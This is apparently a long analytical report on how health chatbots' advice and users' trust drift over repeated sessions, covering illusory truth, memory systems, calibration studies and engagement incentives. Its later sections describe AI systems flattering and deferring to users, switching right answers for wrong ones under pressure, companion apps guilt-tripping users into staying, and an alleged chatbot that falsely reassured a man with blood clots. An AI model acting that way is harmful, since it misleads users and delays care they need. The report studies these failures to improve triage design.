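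Two experiments with medical text offer indirect evidence. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) showed 338 students and then 563 online workers hospital discharge instructions beside an AI-written version. Some of the AI versions were correct, and others contained three deliberate errors in important medical details. People who said they habitually relied on AI trusted both kinds more, and their trust depended less on whether the text contained errors. Putting key passages in bold did not help, even though the original text was on the same screen.

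This is what we would expect if repeated use made people less critical, but Ahmed and colleagues measured reliance only once, with a questionnaire, so people who already trust AI may simply use it more. *From “usefulness” to “dependence”* supports that possibility. Early trust in generative AI predicted people's intention to keep using it about 18 months later, though it explained only about 15% of the variation in that intention. In *But it sounded confident*, people who had used a chatbot for medical advice trusted its advice no more than people who never had. The two findings can both be true, because having ever used a chatbot is a much weaker measure than habitual reliance.

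The longitudinal trials also moved from topic to topic, so they mostly show how people come to regard a chatbot in general. But the bookkeeper keeps asking about the same headache. Research on repeated claims and on judgement under uncertainty suggests how her confidence in one answer could grow.

### Hearing the same claim again

People tend to judge a statement as more likely to be true if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes an early experiment by Hasher and colleagues in which people rated the validity of true and false statements, then rated a mix of old and new ones two and four weeks later. They judged the repeated statements more valid, whether or not they were true. The bookkeeper reads her repeated explanation at similar intervals.

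The usual explanation is that a familiar statement takes less effort to process. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out that ease can be a reasonable cue to truth, because a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one. But repetition also makes a claim easier to process, and people are more aware of the feeling of ease than of its source. The paper reports that repetition increases belief even in claims that contradict what people already believe.

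The effect is small but well established. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated that repetition increases belief by 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, repeated trivia statements up to 27 times and found that belief kept rising, although the second encounter added the most. If that holds for chatbots, the bookkeeper's second conversation would add more to the chatbot's apparent authority than her fourth.

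Whether it does hold is less certain. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* notes that most studies use trivia statements, and few people care much whether those are true. Someone with headaches has a reason to think harder, and each new headache is a reminder that the explanation may be incomplete. But she also repeats the claim herself whenever she tells her husband she has tension headaches or types the phrase into a new chat.

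### Counting one answer several times

Repetition can also mislead a careful reasoner who treats each answer as a separate opinion. In 2003 the economists Peter DeMarzo, Dimitri Vayanos and Jeffrey Zwiebel called this persuasion bias. In their model, people in a group update their beliefs by listening to one another, but they don't account for how much of what they hear is repeated.

The bookkeeper's theory about screens spread this way. Her husband made a guess, and the chatbot repeated it back to her. If she then tells him that the chatbot agrees, he may become more confident too. She now seems to have two opinions supporting the theory, but both come from one remark her husband made while looking at her desk.

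Suppose a symptom has a 10% chance of a serious cause, or odds of 1 to 9, and the chatbot gives an answer that it gives five times as often to people with a benign cause as to people with a serious one. After one such answer, the odds of a serious cause are 1 to 45, or 2.2%, which is still above the 1% referral threshold used in the earlier examples. If the user asks again without adding any facts and counts the same answer as new evidence, she multiplies the odds against a serious cause by five again.

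| Times she has read the answer | Chance of a serious cause, counting it once | Chance if she counts every repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.44% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 0.09% |

After the second answer, she would conclude that she doesn't need a doctor, although her symptom hasn't changed. The second answer would justify lowering the chance to 1% only if it included new evidence that favoured a benign cause by 2.2 to one.

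Asking a chatbot the same question twice can be useful, because language models vary their replies and the second answer may reveal that the first was a fluke. But the second answer can't add a fact about the headache that the user hasn't typed. Asking a different chatbot helps less than it seems to, because it reads the same message and has probably learned from much of the same text. For example, the 15 chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested on psychiatric cases ranked the cases in a similar order of urgency. A GP who examines the bookkeeper's eyes gets evidence that none of the chatbots has. Each new headache is also evidence, and it counts against the first explanation.

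None of the longitudinal trials asked people to estimate the chance of a serious cause before and after a repeated answer, so we don't know how often users double-count in this way, or by how much.

### Why experience hides the errors

Experience is a poor way for users to discover that a chatbot is bad, because serious illness is rare among everyday complaints. Suppose 1% of a person's complaints have a serious cause, and she consults a chatbot about 20 complaints. Suppose also, as in the table, that every missed illness eventually comes to light and that she correctly blames the chatbot.

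| Share of serious causes the chatbot misses | Chance that she sees no miss in 20 consultations |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Half | 90% |
| All, because it always reassures | 82% |

A chatbot that told everyone to rest and drink water would therefore have an apparently perfect record with about four users in five. Suppose a user initially thought the chatbot was equally likely to catch every serious illness or none. Twenty consultations without a miss should raise her confidence that it catches them all only from 50% to 55%. To consider that ten times as likely as the alternative, she would need 230 consultations without a miss, or 19 years at one a month.

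Real feedback is worse than this, because many illnesses get better on their own. The bookkeeper's first headache was gone by morning, so the advice to rest seemed to have worked. A missed illness may not appear for months, and by then the patient may not connect it with the chat. Correct referrals can also look like mistakes, because at a 1% threshold most of the people the chatbot sends to a doctor will turn out to have nothing serious. Users may therefore find a careful chatbot alarmist and a careless one sensible.

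But people can lose trust in a chatbot when they notice its errors. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) studied chatbot advice on computer security. In its pilot, one participant said their trust was "shattered" after the chatbot gave them poor directions for finding a setting and then wrong advice about passwords. Another received good advice on two tasks, then wrong advice about antivirus software and firewalls, which they knew less about. They followed the antivirus advice and said, "It was good getting a straight answer from the chatbot". Two participants are too few to establish a pattern, but the second case shows how trust could carry over from questions people can check to ones they can't. For example, someone who has seen a chatbot explain a cholesterol result correctly may be just as confident in its opinion of a swollen calf.

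### Asking until the answer is reassuring

A worried user may also ask again because she didn't like the first answer. Suppose she has a serious condition, and each answer has an independent 20% chance of wrongly reassuring her. If she asks up to five times and stops once she is reassured, she has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of being wrongly reassured. She may then go to bed instead of seeking care.

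Answers to the same question are rarely independent, so 67% is the upper limit. If the chatbot always repeated its first answer, the figure would stay at 20%. But answers do vary. ChatGPT Health missed one ketoacidosis emergency in 5 of 16 responses. Small changes in wording could increase the variation, and a user who wants reassurance may well soften her description of her symptoms each time she asks.

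Here she ignores most of the answers, which is the opposite mistake to double-counting them. Suppose the chatbot also correctly reassures 80% of people with a harmless condition. Four warnings followed by one reassurance would then favour a serious cause by 64 to 1 if the answers were independent, and by less if they weren't. If she acts only on the fifth answer, she discards the evidence that should have sent her to a doctor. She may also trust that answer more than if it had come first, because she believes she has checked thoroughly.

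### When growing trust is reasonable

Trust could reasonably grow with use, as it does with a mechanic whose repairs last, since current chatbots often give good medical answers. Some evidence suggests that users notice quality. In *But it sounded confident*, people rated inaccurate medical advice about two points lower on trust than accurate advice, a far larger difference than any linked to age, gender or health literacy. The users in the companion study who learned to describe their feelings more clearly may also have received better guidance, which would justify their higher ratings.

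*GROW* (2026), a study of a well-being coach for students, found that trust grew as students returned and saw that the system still reflected the goals they had been working towards. Consistency is a sensible reason to trust a coach, whose job is partly to keep track of goals, but a weaker reason to trust a diagnosis, which can be the same every time and still be wrong. The students also considered whether the coach's role and limits were clear, so a chatbot that states what it can't judge may help users trust it for some tasks and not for others.

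A user's own experience justifies more trust in a chatbot's triage only if she learns what was actually wrong, from an examination or from how the illness developed. Her experience also has to include complaints that might have been serious, and she has to count the misses as well as the successes. A GP's confirmation that the bookkeeper's headaches are tension-type would be some evidence that the chatbot is reliable, but three more answers from the same chatbot would add none.

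A health service or a company can collect this kind of feedback much faster than one person can. If it followed 300 patients whose complaints proved to have a serious cause and found that the chatbot had referred all of them, it could be 95% confident that the chatbot misses fewer than about 1% of such cases. If one complaint in 100 has a serious cause, finding those 300 patients would require following about 30,000 consultations to their outcome. A user who read the results would have good grounds for trusting the chatbot from her first session.

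Safety-netting can also help the user notice an error. If the first reply had set a time limit on the tension-type explanation, the bookkeeper would have been less confident in it by the fifth week.

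## Keeping the system's confidence tied to new evidence

The bookkeeper becomes more confident in an explanation by rereading it, and the software can make a similar mistake. When she asks about her headache a second time, the model's input may include its first answer, because the conversation is still open or because the system stored that answer. Self-anchoring is a shift in a model's confidence caused by having its own earlier answers in its input.

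A health chatbot should change its confidence on a given question only when the clinically relevant information changes. A new symptom, a test result or a correction counts as information. So does the passage of time, because a symptom's persistence is itself evidence. A spouse's guess, the user's wish for reassurance, the number of times the user has asked and the chatbot's last reply don't count.

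A model should still correct its answer when it detects that it overlooked something, but its confidence should not rise just because the user asks again.

### Measuring calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a system's confidence is from its accuracy. A researcher sorts the answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

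ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about headaches.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 (80%) | 10 points | 6 points |
| 60% | 40 | 26 (65%) | 5 points | 2 points |

The ECE is 8 percentage points. If the same people ask again the next day and get the same answers, but the chatbot's confidence has risen to 97% in the first group and 80% in the second, the gaps grow to 17 and 15 points and the ECE rises to 16.2.

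A chatbot can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero and still identify nobody who is ill, for example by telling everyone that their headache is 98% likely to be harmless when 2% have a serious cause. ECE alone also can't show whether confidence follows evidence, because an overconfident model's ECE can improve when it becomes less confident for no reason. Developers also need to check whether the chatbot identifies people who are ill and whether its confidence follows the evidence.

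### Three tests within a conversation

Harshavardhan (2026) predicted in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* that models would become more confident as they built on their own answers. Harshavardhan asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 questions, then sent four follow-ups that added no information, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" Claude's average confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 points and Gemini's by 0.1, but both changes could be due to chance. Almost all the change was on open-ended questions, where Claude's confidence fell by 9.4 points. No model's confidence changed on factual questions.

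Each model received only 15 questions in this part of the study, five of each type. One follow-up question asked what the model was most and least confident about, which may have prompted the doubts Claude expressed.

The study's calibration errors are harder to trust. Over the five turns, GPT-5.2's error was 0.355, 0.196, 0.484, 0.059 and 0.629, which looks more like noise than drift. Harshavardhan also asked each question five times in separate conversations, and Gemini's error dropped from 0.327 the first time to 0.005 the second. Harshavardhan interprets this drop as a natural improvement that self-anchoring prevents, but a model carries nothing over between separate conversations, so it had no way to improve. A fault in the scoring is more likely, and Harshavardhan concedes that the accuracy scores for open-ended questions may be noisy.

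A more direct test is to give the model a turn that contains no useful information. Zhang, Yang and colleagues, from Cambridge and Fudan universities, did this in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026), using guessing games in which a model identifies an object or a city from a series of clues. They replaced the latest clue with an empty exchange, such as the question "Is this a valid hint?" and the answer "Yes". They tried five measures of confidence on four older open-weight models. For one measure, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true". For another, they asked whether the clues so far were sufficient to show that no other answer was possible. The table gives the results for the city game.

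| Model | "Is it true?", before and after an empty turn | "Are the clues sufficient?", before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6% → 85.4% | 44.2% → 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.2% → 88.1% | 14.3% → 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.7% → 35.9% | 41.4% → 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.0% → 66.6% | 65.0% → 53.2% |

Two of the models became 12 to 15 points more confident that their answer was true after an empty turn, which gave no new information. In the object game, the same measure tended to fall. Across both games and all five measures, confidence changed significantly in 18 of 40 comparisons after an empty turn and in 27 after a real clue.

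The sufficiency question suits triage better, because a model can guess tension-type headache correctly and still lack the facts to rule out anything dangerous. A fall in the sufficiency score after a turn with no new clue is safer than a rise, but it still breaks the requirement, because the turn took no evidence away. For Qwen2.5 72B in the city game, the score also fell after a real clue, by 13 points. When the researchers presented the clues as a short summary instead of a conversation, accuracy barely changed, but Qwen2.5 7B's sufficiency score in the object game fell from 63% to 13%. A chatbot that carries a summary of one session into the next could therefore change its confidence just because the format changed.

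Users also push back on answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked three small open-weight models trivia and science questions, then sent messages designed to make them change their answers. They calculated confidence from the probability each model assigned to its own words. On one set of trivia questions, a single persuasive message raised Llama 3.1 8B's expected calibration error from 6.4% to 26.4%. The model often switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and its confidence in its new answers was far higher than their accuracy justified. Among conversations in which its confidence rose, an average of 23.7% had gone from a right answer to a wrong one.

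The researchers reduced the problem with a probe, a small network that uses the model's internal state to estimate how likely the current answer is to be right. They trained it to match the accuracy observed at each turn. On the same trivia questions, its ECE was 5.0% before the persuasive message and 2.3% after it. Because the probe needs access to the model's internals, the developer of a closed model could add one, but a clinic that rents the model could not.

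They also used the probe to steer the model's output, giving extra weight in later turns to wording the model had favoured in the first. This kept accuracy steadier under pressure. The method would be a poor choice for conversations about symptoms, because the first answer would keep its extra weight even when the next message contained a red flag.

Confidence rose, fell or stayed level in these studies depending on the model, the measure and what the user said. Rising confidence is therefore a risk to test for, but it doesn't happen in every long conversation. None of the questions was about a patient's symptoms. The closest medical evidence is the WhatsApp study, in which chatbots withdrew urgent advice after users played down their symptoms.

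### How a stored guess becomes a fact

If the system had no memory, it would not see its earlier answer in a new session. Most memory systems extract short statements from a conversation, later select those that seem relevant, and insert them into the text the model reads before it replies.

Suppose that, in its first reply, the model told the bookkeeper that her headache was probably tension-type and usually harmless. The extraction step might shorten this to "Has benign headaches". This entry omits the word "probably", the date, the symptoms behind the judgement and the fact that a chatbot made it. Eight days later, the model reads it in the same list as her age and her blood pressure tablets. If the model repeats the diagnosis, the system may save that too, making one guess look like a confirmed history.

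ChatGPT has stored temporary complaints as if they were lasting. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 7,051 memory entries from ChatGPT records donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found entries such as "User experiences a persistent dry cough". This was not common, as only 125 entries were mainly about symptoms. For about 95% of all entries, the user's preceding message had not asked the system to remember anything, according to a search for phrases such as "remember this". The audit covers an older version of ChatGPT's memory and did not examine whether the stored symptoms changed later advice.

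*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a user's misconception affects a model's later answers even after it has been corrected. The benchmark, MIST, contains 598 questions on science, medicine and morals. For each question, a language model played a user who stated a plausible misconception, and an assistant politely corrected it. The researchers then asked a model the question, giving it either the whole conversation or the memories that a commercial system had extracted from it. They measured sycophancy as the share of questions that a model answered correctly with no history but answered with the user's mistake when given the conversation or memories.

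| What GPT-5.2 had in front of it | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The extraction step seems to cause most of the sycophancy, because it tends to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction. Firmer objections from the assistant hardly changed the results with Mem0. But when the simulated user admitted the mistake, sycophancy on the moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%, because the admission came from the user.

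Including the assistant's messages in Mem0's extraction cut sycophancy from 4.3% to 2.2% on science and medicine and from 41.0% to 20.3% on moral questions. Replacing the extracted snippets with a summary of the conversation cut it further, to 1.3% and 12.8%. Neither change made the system worse at recalling facts in a separate test. Warning the model that memories might be misconceptions helped less and slightly reduced recall.

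The effect on science and medicine was small, and the 200 medical items test knowledge, such as which base pairs with adenine in DNA. More importantly for the bookkeeper, the user in MIST was wrong and the assistant was right, so keeping the assistant's words preserved the correction. Her unverified diagnosis came from the chatbot, so a memory that kept the chatbot's words without marking them as a guess could make her problem worse.

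Two other benchmarks suggest that models have difficulty setting aside stored beliefs. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models a list of memories and a question that called for an objective answer. The median model deferred to the user's stored beliefs in 97.8% of the sycophancy cases. This was a stress test, in which the researchers searched for cases that would make models fail and counted a failure if any of three replies was poor. Only 17 of the 200 cases concerned health. The researchers' test of a remedy is more informative. When they passed on only memories that closely resembled the question, sycophancy fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. A filter strict enough to block the memory "Has benign headaches" might also block the memory that the user takes blood pressure tablets.

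Adding a newer fact may not override an older one either. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a test with users whose preferences had changed. The memory system A-Mem retrieved both the old and the new preference in 98.6% of cases, but the model, the small Qwen3-8B, answered correctly in only 24.1% of those. If the same happened with symptoms, a system could retrieve an entry about the cough alongside "Has tension headaches" and still give the same advice. Asking the model "Are you sure?" generally made results worse. Telling it to use memories with care helped when they contradicted the evidence, but made it neglect memories it should have used.

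### What memory can reveal

Switching memory off would prevent these errors, but the chatbot would then miss changes that develop over weeks. If the bookkeeper opens a conversation in the fifth week with "headache again", a chatbot with dated records can see that she has had headaches for a month, that they are becoming more frequent, or that they have begun to wake her at night. She may not notice a gradual change herself, and no single session would show it.

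Persistence can be enough to change the advice. Suppose a headache like her first one has a 0.2% chance of a serious cause, and that 10% of harmless headaches and 70% of serious ones are still returning after four weeks. Persistence then multiplies the odds of a serious cause by seven, raising the chance to 1.4%, above the 1% referral threshold used earlier. But if half of the harmless headaches also persist, the chance rises to only 0.28%. Developers therefore need clinical data on each complaint to decide how long it can persist before the system should recommend seeing a clinician.

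*A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares health assistants with and without memory. The researchers built 20 simulated users from real hospital records and had each one talk to an assistant every day for 90 days. Their system, HealthJev, stores lasting facts such as allergies separately from passing symptoms, which it keeps as time-stamped records. Another model scored each day's conversation from 0 to 1. HealthJev averaged 0.668, and an assistant without memory averaged 0.510. Three other memory systems scored 0.634, 0.593 and 0.502, so one did no better than the assistant without memory.

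The comparison favoured memory from the start, because the judge gave credit for recalling earlier information and 86% of the days required it. The researchers didn't measure whether memory led to earlier referral. Their results support the modest claim that a well-designed memory helps a health assistant follow a person's history, and a poorly designed one may not.

### A memory built from observations

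A system can keep a patient's history without keeping its early guess about the cause by storing dated observations instead of diagnoses. "Day 1: pressing headache on both sides after work" stays true even if "Has tension headaches" turns out to be wrong. The record should also distinguish "no" from "not asked". If nobody asked the bookkeeper about coughing on the first evening, her record shouldn't imply that coughing caused no problems then.

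The usual methods of tidying an AI system's memory can erase evidence that a symptom keeps recurring. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) describes the memory in a health coach that Google built for its Fitbit app. It reduces "I like bananas" and "I love bananas" to one entry, "Likes bananas", and when entries conflict or repeat, the newer one replaces the older. This works for tastes, but if the software treated headaches the same way, three episodes would become one entry, and nobody could tell that the headaches kept coming back. HealthJev's time-stamped records avoid this problem, but its trial tested the whole system, so it can't show how much the dates contributed.

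Each entry also needs a source. The bookkeeper felt the pain, her husband blamed the screens, the chatbot suggested tension-type headache, and a GP may later examine her. If the sources are recorded, a model can give the GP's finding more weight than the husband's guess. MIST partly supports this, since keeping both sides of the conversation reduced sycophancy. But Bensal and colleagues did this by relabelling the assistant's messages as the user's, so the memory often attributed the correction to the wrong party. They regard this as an experiment, not a design to copy, and suggest a version that preserves the roles.

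When she returns, the system should reassess her from the facts. It can give the model her dated observations and new message, withhold the earlier diagnosis, and ask how urgently she needs care. It should then compare the result with its previous advice. If the two differ and no fact has changed, at least one is wrong, and the system should follow the more urgent one until a clinician or a further question resolves the difference. Harshavardhan proposes periodically clearing the conversation for a similar reason, but did not test this. Clearing everything would also remove the facts, so the system should withhold only the earlier diagnosis.

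Advice should also expire. The Fitbit coach sets an expiry date for its memories and ignores expired ones unless the user asks about the past, as in "When was the last time I had a fever?" A symptom checker could apply the same idea to reassurance. Advice to rest and take paracetamol might expire after four weeks, or as soon as the user reports a new symptom, but a referral should stay open until the user has seen a clinician. Winslow and colleagues' account shows that a developer can build expiry into a product, but not that doing so improves triage.

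Finally, the software can treat a recurring complaint as a reason to refer, which has the advantage of not depending on the model's confidence. Clinicians would set a limit for each complaint, in weeks or episodes, and a simple counter outside the model would enforce it. The counter must track the symptom itself, such as a headache, rather than how often the person asks about it. After a clinician has assessed the complaint, the counter should reset and respond mainly to changes in the pattern. Otherwise it would keep referring people with long-standing migraine that their doctor already knows about. None of the memory studies tested such a rule.

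These measures reduce privacy, since a dated diary of symptoms reveals more than a two-word label. The system should ask the user before starting a diary, and let them read, correct and delete the entries.

### The headache over six sessions

The table covers the bookkeeper's four conversations and two more. One version of the chatbot stores its verdicts, while the other stores observations and has a four-week limit for headaches that no clinician has assessed.

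| Session | What she writes | Memory that stores verdicts | Memory that stores observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, day 1 | A pressing headache on both sides after work | Saves "Has tension headaches" | Saves the symptoms and the date, and sets the four-week limit |
| 2, day 9 | Three more headaches | Repeats the diagnosis and saves "Recurrent tension headaches" | Adds three episodes and asks what brings them on |
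| 3, day 17 | Her husband blames her screens | Saves "Tension headaches caused by screens" | Records the remark as her husband's opinion, and the advice stays the same |
| 4, day 32 | "Headache again", and later that coughing brings it on | Treats the cough as something that aggravates her tension headaches | Refers her because the limit has passed, asks what has changed, and learns about the cough |
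| 5, day 36 | Which painkiller should she take? | Recommends one for tension headaches | Answers, and asks whether she has reached her GP |
| 6, day 45 | "Another one today" | Says this fits her usual pattern | Finds that a GP examined her on day 39 and ordered a scan, and asks whether anything has changed since |

In the third session, the chatbot that stores verdicts records a cause as well as a diagnosis, although she has reported no new symptom. By the fourth, its memory contains an explanation that easily accounts for the cough. A good model might still recognise the red flag and refer her, so the left-hand path shows a failure that the design allows but does not guarantee.

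The chatbot that stores observations would have given her a routine referral to a GP in the fourth session because of the dates alone, even if she hadn't mentioned the cough. The cough makes the referral more urgent. In the sixth session, the chatbot has a clinician's assessment to work from. If the GP found nothing worrying, it can be more reassuring than before, because that finding is new evidence.

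### Testing with sessions that add nothing

An evaluator could test a health chatbot by adapting the empty turns in the guessing games. They would take cases whose urgency clinicians have agreed on and run each one in several versions that differ only in the sessions inserted before the final question.

| Inserted sessions | Correct effect on the advice |
|---|---|
| None | This is the baseline |
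| The user asks the same question again, once, three times or five times | No change |
| The user reports a relative's guess or asks for reassurance | No change |
| The memory already contains "Has tension headaches" | No change |
| The user reports a red flag | More urgent |
| The user reports a normal examination by a GP who knew all the symptoms | Less urgent, if the clinicians agree |

The last two versions are essential, because a chatbot that ignored everything after the first session would pass the others perfectly.

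If the inserted sessions take place over five weeks, the headache has lasted five weeks, and the advice should change. So the evaluator should either put the repeats on the same evening or state the same duration and number of headaches in the baseline version.

One result to report is the average drift:

drift = average of (p_after − p_baseline)

where p is the chance of a serious cause that the chatbot gives for each case. A negative drift after empty sessions means that repetition alone has made the chatbot more reassuring. The average can hide errors that cancel out, so the evaluator should also count how often the advice drops to a less urgent level. Many chatbots never state a probability, and for them a judge who doesn't know which version produced a reply can rate how urgent it sounds.

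Replies vary by chance, so each version needs several runs. Running the baseline several times shows how much the advice changes when the input stays the same. The number of separate cases matters more than the number of runs. If repetition lowered the urgency in none of 300 independent cases, the evaluator could be 95% confident that it does so in fewer than about 1% of similar cases.

Running the whole test twice, once with a memory of verdicts and once with a memory of observations, would show whether the second design is safer. The product's own extraction software should produce the memories, because it can drop the "probably" from a guess. A smaller round with real people should follow, because the British trial found that simulated patients got much better results than real patients did from the same chatbots.

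## Pressure to keep users engaged, and the rules that counter it

The company that runs the bookkeeper's chatbot could count her four sessions as a success because she kept coming back. Engagement optimisation means shaping a product to increase use, such as time spent, messages sent or return visits. It can cause harm even if nobody wants patients to avoid doctors, when a product team keeps whichever version people use more without checking what happened to the users who were ill.

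Pressure to keep users engaged could weaken referral in three ways. The most direct is through product metrics, because a user told to ring her GP may close the app, while one told that her headache is harmless may stay to ask about painkillers. Training on user approval acts earlier, since a model rewarded for replies people like may learn to reassure them. The source of revenue determines how much the company gains from either effect, since it earns advertising revenue from users' attention and subscription revenue only as long as users want to keep subscribing.

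### An A/B test that the worse reply wins

In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Suppose a company tests two replies to people with recurring headaches. Each group has 10,000 people, including 200 whose headaches have a serious cause (these figures are invented). One reply reassures the user and offers to draw up a headache plan. The other tells the user to see a GP this week and explains why.

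| Result | Reassuring reply | Referring reply |
|---|---|---|
| Users who return within a week | 46% | 38% |
| Ratings that are a thumbs-up | 82% | 74% |
| People with a serious cause who see a clinician | 60 of 200 | 130 of 200 |
| People without one who see a clinician | 980 of 9,800 | 2,940 of 9,800 |

The company can read the first two rows from its own records within days, and the reassuring reply does better on both. With groups this large, the gap in return visits is more than 11 times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. The last two rows depend on what people did after closing the app. If a missed case counts as a loss of 100 units and an unneeded visit as a loss of 1, as in the earlier examples, the total loss is 14,980 for the reassuring reply and 9,940 for the referring reply.

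This harm would barely change the return rate even if the company waited. The 140 people whose illness went unseen make up 1.4% of their group, so if all of them abandoned the chatbot, the return rate would fall by 1.4 points at most. The reassuring reply would still have a return rate more than six points higher.

Some of the extra visits may also come from headaches that nobody has treated. Someone whose GP has found the cause has less reason to ask again, so a return visit about a recurring symptom can mean that the first answer didn't solve the problem.

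### The sycophantic update of April 2025

The best-documented case of commercial testing favouring a worse model concerns ChatGPT's general behaviour. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the mistake. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

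OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, and the training system scores each reply on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The system then adjusts the model to make higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

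A simplified calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the training system scores replies from 0 to 1 on medical quality and on user approval. The referring reply gets 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and the reassuring reply gets 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight on approval, then

total = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval.

The referring reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66 with a weight of 20%, but the reassuring reply wins by 0.75 to 0.65 with a weight of 50%. The preference switches at a weight of one third, when medical quality still counts for most of the score.

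OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it, but no launch test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company went ahead because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

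The episode is strong evidence that a company can release a more sycophantic model because users approve of it. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs-up signal alone, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use changes over time. Neither statement includes triage results, so we don't know whether the updated model referred fewer sick people to doctors.

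### Evidence on metrics and revenue

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. One of its examples is a ChatGPT agent that books a doctor's appointment while the user does something else. But OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. The reassuring reply did better on this measure in the A/B test.

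At the same time, the company announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. These might help someone who has been typing about a symptom for three hours, but they wouldn't help the bookkeeper, who has had four short conversations in five weeks.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation, which reported that OpenAI had optimised the chatbot to increase interaction. The reporters also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. These cases can't show how often such crises happen or whether the chatbot caused them, and the investigation concerned the general chatbot rather than a dedicated health tool.

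Companion apps, which people use for friendship or romance, provide more direct evidence of software that prolongs conversations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how these apps reply when a user says goodbye. Several popular apps often tried to make the user feel guilty or hinted at something the user would miss, and in experiments these replies kept people chatting for longer. A wellness app in the same comparison did not use these tactics, so health products may not behave like companion apps.

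The chatbot that users rate more highly can also be the one they are more likely to return to. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people discuss personal conflicts with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated its replies more highly and were more willing to use it again. A company that stopped training on thumbs-up ratings but still chose between models by return visits might therefore still end up with a sycophantic chatbot.

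The evidence on how revenue affects engagement is mostly reasoning from incentives. A company that charges a flat subscription has little reason to want more messages, because each reply uses computing power, but it has a strong reason to want the user back next month. A company that sells advertising benefits from each visit. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test adverts in ChatGPT, it said they would not appear near sensitive topics such as health. That policy would keep a painkiller advert from appearing beside a health question, but the company could still earn money from a user who comes back for health advice and sees an advert while planning a holiday.

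None of this evidence comes from dedicated health products, so the claim that pressure to keep users engaged weakens referral in those products is an inference. It is strongest for models trained on people's approval, because health products can run on the same general models, and a model that has learned to please people may do so on any subject.

### Liability, reputation and trust

Companies also have reasons to refer too many people. If a chatbot falsely reassures a patient who then dies, the family may have grounds to sue, but hardly anyone sues over an unnecessary trip to the GP.

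Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), ChatGPT told him in October 2024 to see a healthcare provider about a numb thigh. By early 2025 it was writing him a treatment plan, and the complaint alleges that disclaimers became rarer the longer he used it. When he later described dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure, it allegedly told him to rest in a recliner and to consider the condition serious only after 8 to 10 more episodes. In July 2025, hours after ChatGPT told him that tenderness in his groin was probably minor, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. His doctors thought immobility was the likely cause.

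These are allegations by his lawyers, who chose which messages to quote and attribute the replies to a wish to keep him engaged. One message ended by offering "specific strategies to target your situation", which invites a reply, but a helpful assistant with no commercial motive might make the same offer. The alleged replies could also have come from sycophancy, a medical error, or an early diagnosis that the system's memory kept repeating. OpenAI's internal records of how it trained and tested the model would be better evidence of motive than the transcript.

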